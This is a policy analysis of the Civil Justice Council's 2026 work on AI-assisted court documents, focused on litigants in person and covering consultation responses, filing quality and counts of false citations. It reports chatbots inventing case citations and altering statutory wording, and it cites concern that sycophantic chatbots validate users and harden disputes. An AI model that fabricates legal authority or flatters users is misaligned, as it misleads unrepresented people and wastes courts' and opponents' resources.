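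The value of the alert is also doubtful when people do comply. Suppose that 60 of every 100 defences from people without lawyers involve a chatbot, and that six of those 60 contain an invented case. (These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones.) If everyone made an accurate declaration, the judge would have to check 60 documents to find six. As chatbot use spreads, declarations would become less useful for deciding which documents to check. It would usually be better to look for case citations, which the judge can do without a declaration.

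In *The inevitability of AI in court*, the Canadian National Self-Represented Litigants Project accepts that requiring declarations seems fair to all parties, but asks what a court should do once a litigant has confirmed that she used ChatGPT. A judge might check her citations, question her about them or simply trust the document less. Trusting it less would be unfair to a litigant who had carefully checked everything, and would give other litigants a reason not to disclose that they had used AI.

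The group had already given several reasons against general declarations by lawyers. It is becoming hard to tell when someone has used AI, because developers are building it into ordinary software. A declaration could also lead to more questions for the court and more delay. The group was also concerned that naming the tool might make it seem that responsibility had passed from the lawyer to the tool. These objections also apply to litigants in person, and the last probably applies more strongly, since a person with no training might reasonably think that disclosing her use of a chatbot was all she needed to do.

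A declaration could still be useful for litigants in person. The group could treat it as unnecessary for lawyers because a professional already answered for the document. No professional does so for a litigant in person, and a question on the form about where her cases came from might prompt her to look them up before filing. A declaration would also make dishonesty easier to punish. Someone who copies an invented case in good faith has not knowingly misled the court, but she might have done so if she also signed a statement that she had not used AI, knowing it was untrue. This would carry some risk for people who misunderstood the question.

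The group said only that the Council "may wish to consider" whether a further report would be worthwhile. It did not say when that report might be written or by whom.

### What the consultation asked, and whom it reached

The consultation ran for eight weeks, from 17 February to 14 April 2026. *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents Consultation* (2026), the Civil Justice Council's cover sheet for responses, told respondents to email a PDF or Word document and allowed them to answer only the questions that interested them. It asked for their role, job title and organisation, and let them respond publicly, anonymously or in confidence.

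None of the interim report's questions mentioned litigants in person, but Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* (2026) quoted the group's reasoning about them at some length. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) described their omission as a gap that might need attention later, possibly including restrictions.

Those who wrote about litigants in person did so without being asked. That makes it more striking that the subject came up so often, but it also limits what the responses can show. The group had not asked anyone to choose between guidance, a declaration and a binding duty to check citations, and most of those who raised the subject gave it a few sentences.

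### Equal treatment or a separate inquiry

The Association of Costs Lawyers wanted the strictest approach. In its response, which it publicised on 23 April, it argued that every court document should carry a declaration stating whether AI had been used, including documents written by lawyers, unregulated costs drafters and litigants in person. The declaration would cover only AI that generated or materially altered the substance of a document, so nobody would have to declare using a spellchecker. The association also suggested that signatories might confirm they had checked any AI-generated material.

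One of its reasons was that litigants in person might file inaccurate or invented material, wasting the court's time and the other side's money, and no professional code would stop them. It also feared that they would enter highly sensitive personal information into chatbots without realising the consequences. All the members who answered its survey were worried about confidentiality.

A declaration could help with the first problem if it led someone to check the document. It would help much less with the second, because a litigant would need the warning before she started drafting. By the time she signed the declaration, she would already have typed her medical history or her opponent's bank details into the chatbot.

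The Bar Council, which speaks for nearly 18,000 barristers, thought that litigants in person needed further, specific consideration. It acknowledged AI's benefits for access to justice but thought the unreliability of general chatbots had caused significant problems for the courts, and for litigants themselves as consumers. Its detailed answers covered only people with lawyers. It also suggested that the Civil Justice Council should reconsider its general practice of treating all litigants the same way if it might take a different view of some requirement for people without lawyers.

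The Bar Council saw no reason, though, to exempt litigants in person from the interim report's proposed prohibitions on using AI, chiefly to generate the content of trial witness statements, since the same public interest applied. That is convincing as far as the evidence is concerned, because a judge needs to hear what the witness remembers, and a chatbot can distort that memory whether or not the witness has a lawyer. But the prohibition would be harder on a witness without one. A represented witness can ask a solicitor to turn her recollections into a clear statement, while the homeowner would lose the only drafting help she has.

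The Law Society, the solicitors' body, put more emphasis on guidance. It called for "urgent" guidance from the Solicitors Regulation Authority and from HM Courts and Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts. This should explain what the courts expect of everyone who uses AI in a case, including litigants in person, as Carey reported in *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents* (2026). It also supported simple duties, in certain circumstances, to disclose AI use or to declare that AI had not been used, but preferred new rules to be phased in rather than an immediate change to the Civil Procedure Rules.

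The courts service would be a sensible author for guidance of this kind because it deals with every party, whereas a regulator's guidance reaches solicitors. It could put a short warning beside the form on which the homeowner writes her defence. The Law Society wanted the guidance to be simple and accessible, and asked the Ministry of Justice to review AI across the whole justice system and consult the public (Today's Family Lawyer, *Law Society calls for public consultation on use of AI in courts*, 2026). When it announced its position on 12 May, it warned that disclosure rules would not be enough without guidance, training and good governance (Sareen, *Law Society Says AI Court Guidance Lags Behind Rising Use*, 2026).

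In Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI* (2026), the society's legal technology committee agreed that the Council should deal with lawyers first, because a focused inquiry was more likely to produce workable rules than one covering every use of AI at once. It asked the Council to look at litigants in person "in due course". It noted that AI might be the first or only help some of them received, and wanted any future approach to deal with inaccuracy and misunderstanding without discouraging legitimate use.

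The committee came closest to opposing rules for litigants in person, but it asked only for care in designing them. It did oppose a general duty on lawyers to disclose AI use in pleadings, partly because the parties might argue about how much computer help was enough to require disclosure. A company's solicitor could start the same argument with a litigant in person, who would be less able to answer it.

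### The responses that left them out

Claimants' lawyers raised the same worry on their own behalf. In its response to the Civil Justice Council, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed declarations on documents that a named lawyer takes responsibility for, because it feared "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about procedure that add cost and delay to the main case. It didn't mention litigants in person, which is understandable given the question and the fact that its members' clients have lawyers. It did say that legal professionals have the means to check whether a cited case is an AI hallucination. The judiciary's guidance is based on the assumption that people without lawyers lack those means.

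The law firm Weightmans, which acts for insurers, also responded to the consultation. In its later commentary, *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), the firm welcomed the prospect of no new rules on legal drafting and advised insurers to review how their own lawyers and experts used AI. The commentary did not discuss litigants in person, although insurers' lawyers face them in court.

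None of the charities that help people without lawyers appears to have published a response, though some may have replied in confidence or anonymously. Their evidence would have been especially useful because their advisers see people before they file anything, while lawyers on the other side usually see only the finished document. Advisers may know why someone used a chatbot, whether she understood that it could invent cases, and whether she would have defended the claim at all without it.

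The public responses on this subject therefore come mainly from bodies that represent lawyers. These bodies know what a false citation costs the other side. They also have a commercial interest in people using lawyers instead of chatbots, although the Law Society and the Birmingham committee recognised that AI could widen access to justice. The responses are good evidence that the profession wanted the Council to deal with litigants in person, but much weaker evidence of what these litigants would understand, follow or find helpful.

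The working group nonetheless took a clear message from the consultation as a whole. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported that the responses had called for guidance for litigants in person, even though this was outside the terms of reference.

### The July 2026 update

The Council published the consultation's outcome in July. On pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents prepared by lawyers, it found "a high degree of alignment across respondents", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). Most thought professional responsibility was enough. The Association of Costs Lawyers' call for a declaration on every document evidently won little support. Respondents disagreed more about witness statements, and the group was still considering whether declarations would add anything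 to existing safeguards such as cross-examination.

The update also set out the group's "direction of travel", which included "recognising the distinct and evolving challenges posed by litigants in person". In February the group had stressed that these litigants' errors were not specific to AI. The new wording suggests that the consultation responses, or judges' experience in the meantime, had made that view seem less adequate, but the phrase is too short to show which. It also mentions only the challenges that these litigants pose, whereas the February report had given equal attention to what AI might do for them.

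In the same article, Legal Futures covered a ruling by the Court of Appeal's criminal division on a rape trial in which a prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The court allowed the case to go ahead but said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing to give evidence in this way. The ruling concerned criminal trials, while the Council's group was looking at civil documents, but a litigant in person is often the main witness in her own case. She may use a chatbot to draft her legal argument, which the group did not want to discourage, and then use it to practise for the questions she will face at the hearing. She is unlikely to know that judges might see these uses very differently.

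The group had recognised the issue but had not yet committed to any particular measure. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026), the group planned to do more work on witness statements and then draft its recommendations to the Council. The final report was due later that year. Meanwhile, judges continued to deal with AI-assisted filings from litigants in person under the October 2025 guidance.

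## What AI-assisted filings looked like in 2026

By mid-2026 judges disagreed about the quality of AI-assisted documents from litigants in person. Some senior judges thought they were better than what people used to write unaided. Others had received a skeleton argument longer than most novels, or a statute to which a chatbot had added words. The Council's working group had little evidence on either access to justice or the accuracy of filings when it weighed one against the other. More evidence has come out since, but it is mostly impressions, surveys and collections of individual cases, and very little of it comes from the County Court.

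### Documents that judges found clearer

The Lady Chief Justice told peers in June that many judges found AI-assisted submissions easier to digest than unaided ones. She was relaying her colleagues' impressions, and those judges see only the finished document, so they have to guess what the same person would have written without help.

Sir Colin Birss went further that autumn at a conference of legal regulators in London, shortly before he became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. As Rose reported, he said that a real lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but that many people who use chatbots would never see a lawyer. For them, a chatbot was "better than what they had before", and they often made "more relevant points" than they would have made alone. He accepted that this was not true of every document. He also worried that AI might hide a litigant's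 lack of mental capacity to conduct a case.

A chatbot might make a document more relevant. Without help, the homeowner in the building dispute might write three pages about the builder's rudeness and one line about the leaking roof. A chatbot will probably put the leak first, because defences to building claims usually do, and leave out most of the rudeness. That gives the judge a document she can use, and a litigant could delete every case citation from it and still keep most of what these judges liked.

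At least one judge thought that apparent use of AI had made a claimant's documents harder to understand. CX, a claimant in an employment tribunal, won 21 complaints of discrimination and harassment against the Secretary of State for Justice and was awarded £53,782.86 in compensation. CX then asked the tribunal to reconsider the award and sent in four documents. The Law Gazette reported that Employment Judge Annand refused the application and said that documents apparently created by AI would have been easier to understand if the claimant had used "their own words".

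A chatbot can save a judge time by turning a rambling account into a page of numbered paragraphs, or waste it by adding legal language to a simple complaint. The result probably depends a good deal on what the litigant asked for.

### Who asks a chatbot about a legal problem

Birss's argument holds for people who would otherwise have had no help. Surveys give a rough idea of how many chatbot users are in that position.

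In December 2025 and January 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people through Prolific, an online research panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of these, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Using an online panel may skew the figure more, since people who answer online surveys are presumably more at ease with computers than the general public.

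Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (2026) reported that only 6% had used a chatbot and nothing else. The researchers concluded from this that people were adding chatbots to other sources of help rather than replacing them. The article leaves it unclear what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of everyone with a dispute, more than a third of the chatbot users had no other help, and Birss's description fits a large minority of them. If it is 6% of the chatbot users, it comes to about 14 people. Either way, those who had other help may have got it from a friend or a website and never spoken to a lawyer.

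People most often used chatbots to ask direct questions about their rights and options. Drafting was also common, but the examples in the Legal Futures article are complaint letters, refund requests and formal warnings, which people write before a dispute reaches court. According to Local Government Lawyer, 77 participants shared their chatbot conversations with the researchers. Sharing was voluntary, so they may have left out conversations that embarrassed them.

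Among people with disputes, chatbot users were younger and more likely to be male and in work. Chatbot use was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. JUSTICE's researchers thought the gap in access to justice might be widening for women, older people and the unemployed. The working group treated AI as a possible help to people who can't afford a lawyer, but those with the least money and the fewest other options may use it least.

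Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor as Master of the Rolls, had described much wider use in a speech on 4 February 2026, saying that "almost every individual litigant in person and small business" now turned to AI first, according to the law firm CMS's *How AI is repshaping the legal system* (2026). JUSTICE's one in six does not disprove this, because most legal disputes never reach a court, and someone who has to write a defence within 14 days has a much stronger reason to use ChatGPT than someone arguing with a shop about a refund. Some of the disputes in the survey were also nearly two years old. But Vos gave no source for "almost every" in the passages that CMS quotes, and nobody has surveyed County Court litigants about their use of AI.

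*Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, in which 39% said they would consider asking AI about a legal question instead of a solicitor. Saying they would consider it does not mean they would do it. The main attractions were speed, round-the-clock availability and price, each chosen by a little over 40%. Perhaps more usefully, 29% gave as a reason that they could easily verify the advice. According to the judiciary's guidance, people without lawyers cannot easily do this, and Mrs Harber's experience with nine invented tax decisions supports the guidance.

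### Whether the help works

None of this shows that a chatbot leaves anyone better off. The most thorough review of the evidence on this question is *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), which the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, commissioned from Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge. In July 2026, the review identified 45 AI tools in use or in development across administrative, civil and family justice in the UK. According to Jones, only seven had any publicly available evaluation.

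Evaluators mostly asked the people operating the tools how much time they saved and whether they were satisfied with the output. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people whose cases an AI-assisted process had sorted, advised on or decided in a UK justice setting. She accepted that a faster system in itself contributes to access to justice. But a court could process the homeowner's defence twice as quickly and still leave her not knowing why she had lost.

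Most of the 45 tools are for staff and professionals, so this finding mainly concerns official and commercial systems. Even less is known about litigants who use ChatGPT at home. Sargeant treats their use as happening outside any design or pilot process, so no organisation can collect results from it.

Nobody in the UK seems to have run a randomised trial of AI help for people writing a defence. Researchers would offer the help to a random half of the group, ask judges to read all the defences without knowing who had been offered it, and follow the cases to the end. The government had no tool of its own ready for such a trial. In late 2025 *Justice Chatbots*, a Ministry of Justice web page about one of its AI projects, listed assistants for the public at the "scan" phase, in which officials were still looking at possible uses. In June 2026 the Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the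 lawyers' regulators, published two reports on how well consumers are protected when they use AI legal tools, which it had commissioned because very little research existed.

There is better evidence that people often leave out the facts of their situation when they ask a chatbot for legal help. According to Jones, Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people had typed into a legal tool running on GPT-4. In 70% of them, the person gave no facts about their situation. In about a third, the person asked what to do, which is hard to answer without facts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current chatbots may be better at asking for missing information, but how people ask questions has probably changed less than the models have.

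A homeowner who types "can I refuse to pay a builder" will get a general answer about defective work. She might not mention that she signed a form accepting the extension, because she doesn't know it matters, whereas a solicitor would ask to see the paperwork.

In a Scottish case from September 2026, the judge thought AI had led the claimants to bring a claim largely unsupported by evidence, according to the barrister Gordon Exall, who writes the blog *Civil Litigation Brief*. The judge said AI may prompt lay people to say the right things in their pleadings but "cannot furnish the evidence needed to establish those statements". Better drafting can make this problem worse. An unaided claimant who can't explain what the other side did wrong may give up or get an early warning from the court, whereas one with convincing particulars may continue to a hearing and lose after costs have mounted.

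### A skeleton argument of 132,000 words

The problem with the year's best-known AI-assisted filing was its length, not invented cases. Mr Hancox was appealing to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which has its own procedural rules, after an employment tribunal struck out his claim. Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure* lists the case as *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others* and notes that he used ChatGPT to create his skeleton argument. Exall, who wrote about the judgment on 17 September, says the skeleton argument ran to 300 pages and 132,000 words, when the limit was 20 pages. The appeal tribunal held that litigants remain responsible for documents they create this way and must comply with the rules.

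At 250 words a minute, the skeleton argument would take nearly nine hours to read. Someone on the other side also has to read it, and may be charging by the hour. Litigants used to need weeks to write 300 pages, and few had the stamina. ChatGPT has removed most of the work of writing a document that long, but it still takes as much work to read.

Checking citations would not solve the problem of length, since all 132,000 words could be accurate. A page limit would address it more directly, and Birss has proposed one for litigants in person. But Mr Hancox was already subject to a limit and exceeded it fifteen times over. His case attracted attention because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how long the average AI-assisted skeleton argument is.

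Some errors in 2026 were harder to spot than an invented case. In November Exall described a ruling in which AI had added words to legislation, producing what the court called "plausible but inaccurate" material. The legislation was real, so a judge who searched for it would find it and would have to compare the wording to discover the problem. A litigant without legal training could also check her draft against the official text on the government's free database, provided she knows the database exists and opens the right version.

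Lawyers who face litigants in person described more everyday problems to the Law Gazette. The owner of a family law firm complained of a list of ChatGPT citations that were "all rubbish" but took a long time to work through. David Robinson, co-owner of Wildcat Law, mentioned long emails with no real point of law and letters that applied American legal principles. He had also seen invented material from other solicitors. Two lawyers at the firm DWF thought AI was increasing the number of claims without merit.

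Solicitors are in some ways better placed than judges to notice these things, because they also receive the emails and letters that never reach a court. But they receive them as opponents, and they will remember a bad document that wasted an afternoon longer than several adequate ones. None of the solicitors quoted gave a count. Their accounts establish that bad documents exist and that clients pay for the time spent on them, but not whether such documents are typical.

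### Counting false citations

The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, has tried to count UK cases involving AI hallucinations or fake citations. He knew of two or three in February 2025 and had collected 100 by late October 2026. He provisionally listed 64 under litigants in person and 18 under lawyers and law firms. The other 18 were mixed, unclear or in other categories.

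Lee includes suspected and disputed AI errors as well as confirmed ones, and some of the research entries in his total may concern the same judgment. His litigant in person category also includes companies without lawyers and lawyers who represent themselves. He warns that the figures do not establish how often one group makes errors compared with another.

The statistic that 64% of false citations come from people without lawyers could influence policy, but comparing error rates requires knowing how many documents each group files and how many citations those documents contain. The 64% looks high beside the County Court, where parties without lawyers made up about 39% of all parties in defended claims in late 2025 (58% of defendants and 20% of claimants), but only five of Lee's entries come from that court. Nearly half come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where people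 more often appear without lawyers. Lawyers also probably cite more cases in each document, and have colleagues who may catch false citations before filing.

The tracker also relies on published decisions. Few County Court judgments appear online, so the tracker's five entries from that court give almost no indication of how often its judges see invented cases. The Council's recommendations are mainly about the County Court and the High Court, which accounts for another 17 entries. The remaining entries are mostly from tribunals that work under different rules.

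The rise from three to 100 in twenty months means that judges wrote about the problem much more often, but factors other than more errors could have contributed. After *Ayinde*, judges and opposing lawyers knew what to look for, and the judiciary's guidance encouraged judges to ask. Lee presumably also became better at finding cases, as people who read his tracker sent him more.

The anonymous newsletter AI Briefing's *Legal Edition* (2026) put the global total at more than 1,227 court filings in about April 2026, with people who had no lawyer involved in 59% of cases. It gives no source. The numbers may come from the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, which collects court decisions about invented material and so misses anything that judges overlooked or dealt with without comment. The 59% figure only weakly confirms the 64%, since both counts rely on published decisions and probably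 share some British cases.

Professionals still make these mistakes too. In July Exall reported that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had filed documents relying on cases that did not exist. Its lawyers have professional duties and paid access to legal databases, yet the service had not checked that the cases were real, as courts expect litigants in person to do.

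### How accurate the current models are

Lee wrote that in early 2025 he had expected the technology to improve so much that false citations would no longer be a significant problem by now. His tracker could have grown even if he was right about the models, because more people may be using them. For illustration, suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot to write a defence one year, and 100 of the defences contain an invented case. The next year the chatbot invents cases a fifth as often, but 10,000 people use it. Judges would then see 200 defences with an invented case, twice as many as the year before.

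The mother in *D (A Child)* sent her document to the court nine months before anyone exposed the false cases in it, so some of the decisions that Lee added in October 2026 may concern drafts written with 2025 models.

Tests would be a better guide than court cases, but they go out of date quickly. An error rate from 2023 or 2024 describes programs most people have stopped using. Sargeant found that the tools studied in the research literature increasingly differed from those people used in practice, and that evaluators tended to set narrow tasks in controlled conditions. A model might correctly answer every test question about building law and still mislead a homeowner who forgot to mention a form she had signed.

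The research Sargeant reviewed indicated that models built for legal work were more reliable on UK legal tasks than general ones. General chatbots are free or cheap, though, and specialist tools often aren't. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that successful litigants in person had paid £1,488 for an AI research subscription and recovered the cost in November 2026. Such a subscription would cost about a quarter of the £6,000 in dispute between the builder and the homeowner, and only the winner could hope to get the money back.

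The Uswitch survey gives a rough measure of harm. Rose reported that nearly a quarter of people who had asked AI for advice said some of it was wrong and had caused a real problem. The figure covers advice of every kind, including health and relationships, and relies on people's own judgement of what went wrong and why. It also misses people who never found out that the advice they followed was bad, such as a defendant who pays a bill she didn't owe because a chatbot told her she had no defence.

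### Whether there are more claims

More claims require more hearings, even if the claims are as accurate as before. Vos had this in mind in his February speech when he predicted "many more civil claims", because a litigant can now produce one with AI for nothing instead of paying a lawyer. The Law Gazette later quoted the passage in an article about courts already receiving large amounts of "slop", but Vos was making a forecast and gave no figures to show that the increase had begun.

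The record number of County Court claims between April and June 2026 supports him less than it seems to, because much of the rise probably came from parking claims, which companies were already bringing in bulk without chatbots. In late 2025 only a fifth of claimants in defended claims had no lawyer, so even a large increase in claims by individuals would increase the total only modestly.

Chatbots might have more effect on defendants. Someone who would have ignored a claim form and received a default judgment can now produce a defence in an evening. Defendants contested 15% more claims in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, but they still contested about 14 for every 100 that claimants started, the same ratio as in 2025. If chatbots were leading large numbers of people to defend themselves, that ratio should have gone up.

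The County Court figures so far show no clear sign of an AI effect in either direction, but the comparison is crude. Some defences answer claims from the previous quarter, and a surge in parking claims could hide a change in other kinds of case if people contest parking claims less often.

The rise has been sharper in employment tribunals, where claims against employers went up by 39% in a year and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The headline overstates the evidence, since judges' warnings that AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions don't show that it caused the extra claims. New claims by individuals rose 28% between April and June 2026 compared with a year before. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate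 Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) noted that judges described AI's contribution to the complexity of claims as anecdotal.

Redundancies and changes in employment law also affect how many people claim, but AI could plausibly matter more in tribunals than in the County Court. An employee pays no fee to start a tribunal claim, so the difficulty of writing one was a larger part of what deterred people.

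The law firm Penningtons is more confident about the cause. Its *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* attributes the rise of litigants in person there "to a considerable extent" to claims prompted by AI, and says these litigants' documents are getting longer and quote more law. Its figure for litigants in person, one case in three, comes from government statistics for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so it can serve as a baseline but cannot show that a rise has happened. The firm's comment on length is first-hand and fits what the solicitors told the Law Gazette.

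Accounts from abroad add little so far. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot?* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes Americans using AI to fight civil cases alone as legal costs rise. It is another account of people doing this, but American courts differ too much from the County Court, especially on costs, for their experience to predict how many people will do the same here.

Chatbots may also talk people out of disputes. Research for the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, suggests that unhappy clients were asking AI whether to complain and that it was more likely to influence them not to, as reported by Rose (2026), in *LeO*. Complaining about a solicitor is different from bringing a court claim, and some of those clients may have had good grounds. Richard Dawson, who advises law firms on AI, told the Law Gazette that a badly governed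 chatbot never tells a litigant that a claim has no merit, but the research is a reason to doubt that chatbots always encourage disputes. If they discourage some weak claims while making others easier to bring, the number of claims could rise or fall, and court figures would show only those that went ahead.

### The risk of hardening a dispute

Dawson's worry has more support, or at least more argument behind it, in the family courts. In November 2026 the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory published a report by Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service. She was concerned about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Hilborne (2026) reported in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* that Byrom thought this could turn good-faith litigants into "intransigent ones" and undermine efforts to settle disputes. She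 thought it could also encourage domestic abusers and help them produce convincing court documents in large numbers.

Byrom described risks, some of them based on research into how chatbots affect people's social judgement. She did not count family cases that AI had made worse. Separated parents who must go on dealing with each other also have more to lose from a hardened position than a builder and a homeowner who need never meet again. But a chatbot could still harden someone's position in a civil case. According to Legal Futures, JUSTICE's researchers found people telling chatbots that they felt "lost and powerless", and were concerned that a model trained to be friendly and validating might give less reliable advice. A homeowner who asks a chatbot for reassurance about her defence may get it, and turn down an offer to settle for £2,000.

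If a solicitor had told her to refuse that offer, she could complain to the Legal Ombudsman or sue for negligence. Byrom pointed out that legal services regulation does not cover AI-assisted information people get before going to court. Hilborne reports that Byrom concluded that litigants who rely on a general tool such as ChatGPT face a risk "for which there is currently no redress".

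## The final report of October 2026 and its recommendation on litigants in person

The final report, published on 29 October 2026, contains 15 recommendations, most of them about lawyers, witnesses and experts. For litigants in person, the working group recommended only that the Council and the rule committee look at the subject urgently. The report therefore did not change the duties that litigants in person owe the court when they use a chatbot to write their documents.

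### Three accounts of one recommendation

The legal press described this recommendation in three slightly different ways. Legal Futures reported that consultation responses had called for guidance, so the group wanted the Council, working with the rule committee, to consider this "as a matter of urgency". Local Government Lawyer wrote that the two bodies should urgently consider introducing guidance. Carolino wrote that the Council should urgently address the approach to AI use by litigants in person, and that the rule committee should then revise the new practice direction if the Council's recommendations require it.

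The difference matters because a court can strike out a statement of case for failure to comply with a practice direction, whereas a litigant who ignores guidance, such as a leaflet about checking citations, has broken no rule.

The three accounts are probably compatible. Carolino describes two steps, and the Council could recommend guidance at the first. A practice direction can also contain guidance, and the group wants the new one to include some for lawyers. On this reading, the group asked the Council to decide on an approach without choosing between advice and binding duties itself. The words "as needed" also allow the Council to conclude that the practice direction needs no change.

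The rule committee still has to draft the practice direction, and the senior judiciary has to make it. If the Council works quickly, the first version could cover litigants in person. Otherwise the civil courts will have a practice direction on AI written for lawyers, and the committee will have to revise it later.

### No deadline, and nobody obliged to act

The Council can only advise, so it cannot make the rule committee act. Its working group addressed the recommendation on litigants in person partly to the Council itself, which can accept, postpone or drop it.

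The only indication of timing in the three press accounts is the phrase "as a matter of urgency". None mentions a deadline, a new working group or a progress report, and as of early December the Council does not appear to have announced any of these.

The people involved are a stronger reason to expect action than the recommendation's wording. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the Council as Master of the Rolls, and minutes of a May 2025 meeting of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025) also list him as that committee's chair. The Deputy Head of Civil Justice runs the committee day to day, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025*, and Sir Colin Birss held that post when he began leading the AI working group. As Vos's successor, Birss presumably now heads both bodies that his group asked to act. He can put the subject on both agendas, though it will compete with other civil justice business.

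Anyone checking progress will have to rely on routine publications. The rule committee publishes minutes and answers questions at an annual open meeting, and its annual report lists new practice directions, consultations and future business. The Council's own annual reports are slower. The Civil Justice Council (2026) published its 2024–25 report in March 2026, about a year after the period it covers, so a report on the months after October 2026 might not appear until early 2028.

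The first inquiry took 21 months from the Council's decision to set up a working group to the final report. A second inquiry of the same length, starting in November 2026, would finish in August 2028, and the rule committee would still have to draft any changes. It could well be faster, since the group has already studied the technology and other countries' rules. But it would need evidence from people the first inquiry barely reached, such as advice charities and litigants themselves.

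### A scheme designed around lawyers

The report puts the main responsibility for AI use on lawyers and their regulators. According to Legal Futures, the group wanted the regulators, including the Legal Services Board, to explore joint guidance and ensure that professional training covers responsible AI use. Joint guidance would give a solicitor and a barrister working on the same case the same advice. The Law Society had been more specific, asking the Solicitors Regulation Authority for clear guidance and a review of its code of conduct, as reported in New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*.

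The new practice direction would supplement this guidance. It would "consolidate and clarify" the courts' existing approach to the accuracy of lawyers' AI-assisted work, how lawyers verify it and who is responsible for it, and would explain the existing sanctions for misuse. Much of it would presumably restate the principles from *Ayinde* so that lawyers can find them without reading the judgment.

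The practice direction would also give guidance on particular tasks, such as preparing witness statements. It might cover disclosure, the stage at which parties show each other relevant documents, but another working group is still reviewing the disclosure rules. Lawyers already use AI in disclosure. The glossary in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance describes systems that learn from documents a lawyer has selected by hand, then search a very large collection for similar ones. Legal Futures reported in February that the interim report saw no need for declarations about this use of AI, because it was long established and anecdotal evidence suggested that parties were cooperating.

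Separate recommendations would introduce declarations about AI for witnesses of fact and experts. The table shows how each part of the scheme applies to someone without a lawyer.

| Part of the scheme | Who would act | Effect on a litigant in person |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and training for lawyers | The professional regulators | None directly |
| Practice direction on accuracy, checking and sanctions | The rule committee drafts it | Its main provisions concern lawyers |
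| Declarations about evidence | The rule committee | Can apply if she gives evidence or uses an expert |
| AI use by litigants in person | The Council, with the rule committee | Nothing until they decide on an approach |

The group also decided against making lawyers declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments, or name the tools they had used. It did not recommend making parties apply for the court's permission before using AI to prepare material. A permission rule that covered people without lawyers would have been close to a ban, because a defendant has 14 days to reply to a claim and an application to use ChatGPT could easily take longer than that to reach a judge.

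### Judging what the AI did to the document

The practice direction would take what the report calls a "functional, risk-based approach". "Functional" means that the approach considers what the AI did to a document, regardless of which program was used. Suppose a barrister asks ChatGPT to correct the punctuation in her skeleton argument and then to write the section on time limits. Only the second use creates substantive content, and it would do so equally if she used the assistant built into her word processor. The group explained its proposed declaration for witnesses in the same way, saying that what matters is how the AI has affected the statement and that using a particular tool is not in itself a problem.

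The risk-based part means asking how much harm that use could do to the case. An opponent can look up a suspicious precedent, but if a chatbot has rewritten a witness's account of a roof leak, nobody can check what she would have written without it. This difference helps explain why the group recommended declarations for evidence but not for legal argument.

The interim report had drawn a similar line. Its proposals, summarised in Local Government Lawyer's *Court documents and AI*, essentially required declarations where AI had generated evidence, and exempted administrative uses such as transcription and spellchecking. The final report's test is whether AI has "generated or influenced" the substantive content. This wording is better suited to a dictation program that tidies up a witness's words as it transcribes them, because the program is nominally doing an exempt task but may change her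 evidence.

Such a test should also last longer than a list of approved or prohibited tools, which would be out of date within months. Its weakness is the word "influenced". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count as influence.

A lawyer drafting a statement of case or skeleton argument seldom needs to know exactly which uses of AI the test covers, because she doesn't have to declare any. This would matter much more if the Council applied the same test to litigants in person. A homeowner might ask a chatbot whether she has to pay for defective work, read the answer and then write every word of her defence herself. The chatbot has probably influenced the substance of her defence, since she may have learned from it what her defence was. Read broadly, the test would cover almost everyone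 who had asked a chatbot about their case, including people who used it only to understand the claim against them.

### Where professional responsibility runs out

If ChatGPT drafts two identical defences, and a solicitor signs one and a homeowner the other, the substantive content of both is AI-generated under the functional test. The solicitor still has nothing to declare, because her professional duties are supposed to ensure that she has checked the defence. The Bar Council had supported this approach in its consultation response. Lawrence Akka KC, who chairs its IT panel, pointed out that barristers already have a regulator and must follow its code of conduct.

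The safeguard for legal argument is the lawyer's professional status. Under the functional test, the homeowner's defence carries the same risk, but the scheme does not require anyone to address it before she files the defence. She has no regulator to issue guidance and no compulsory training that could include a session on AI.

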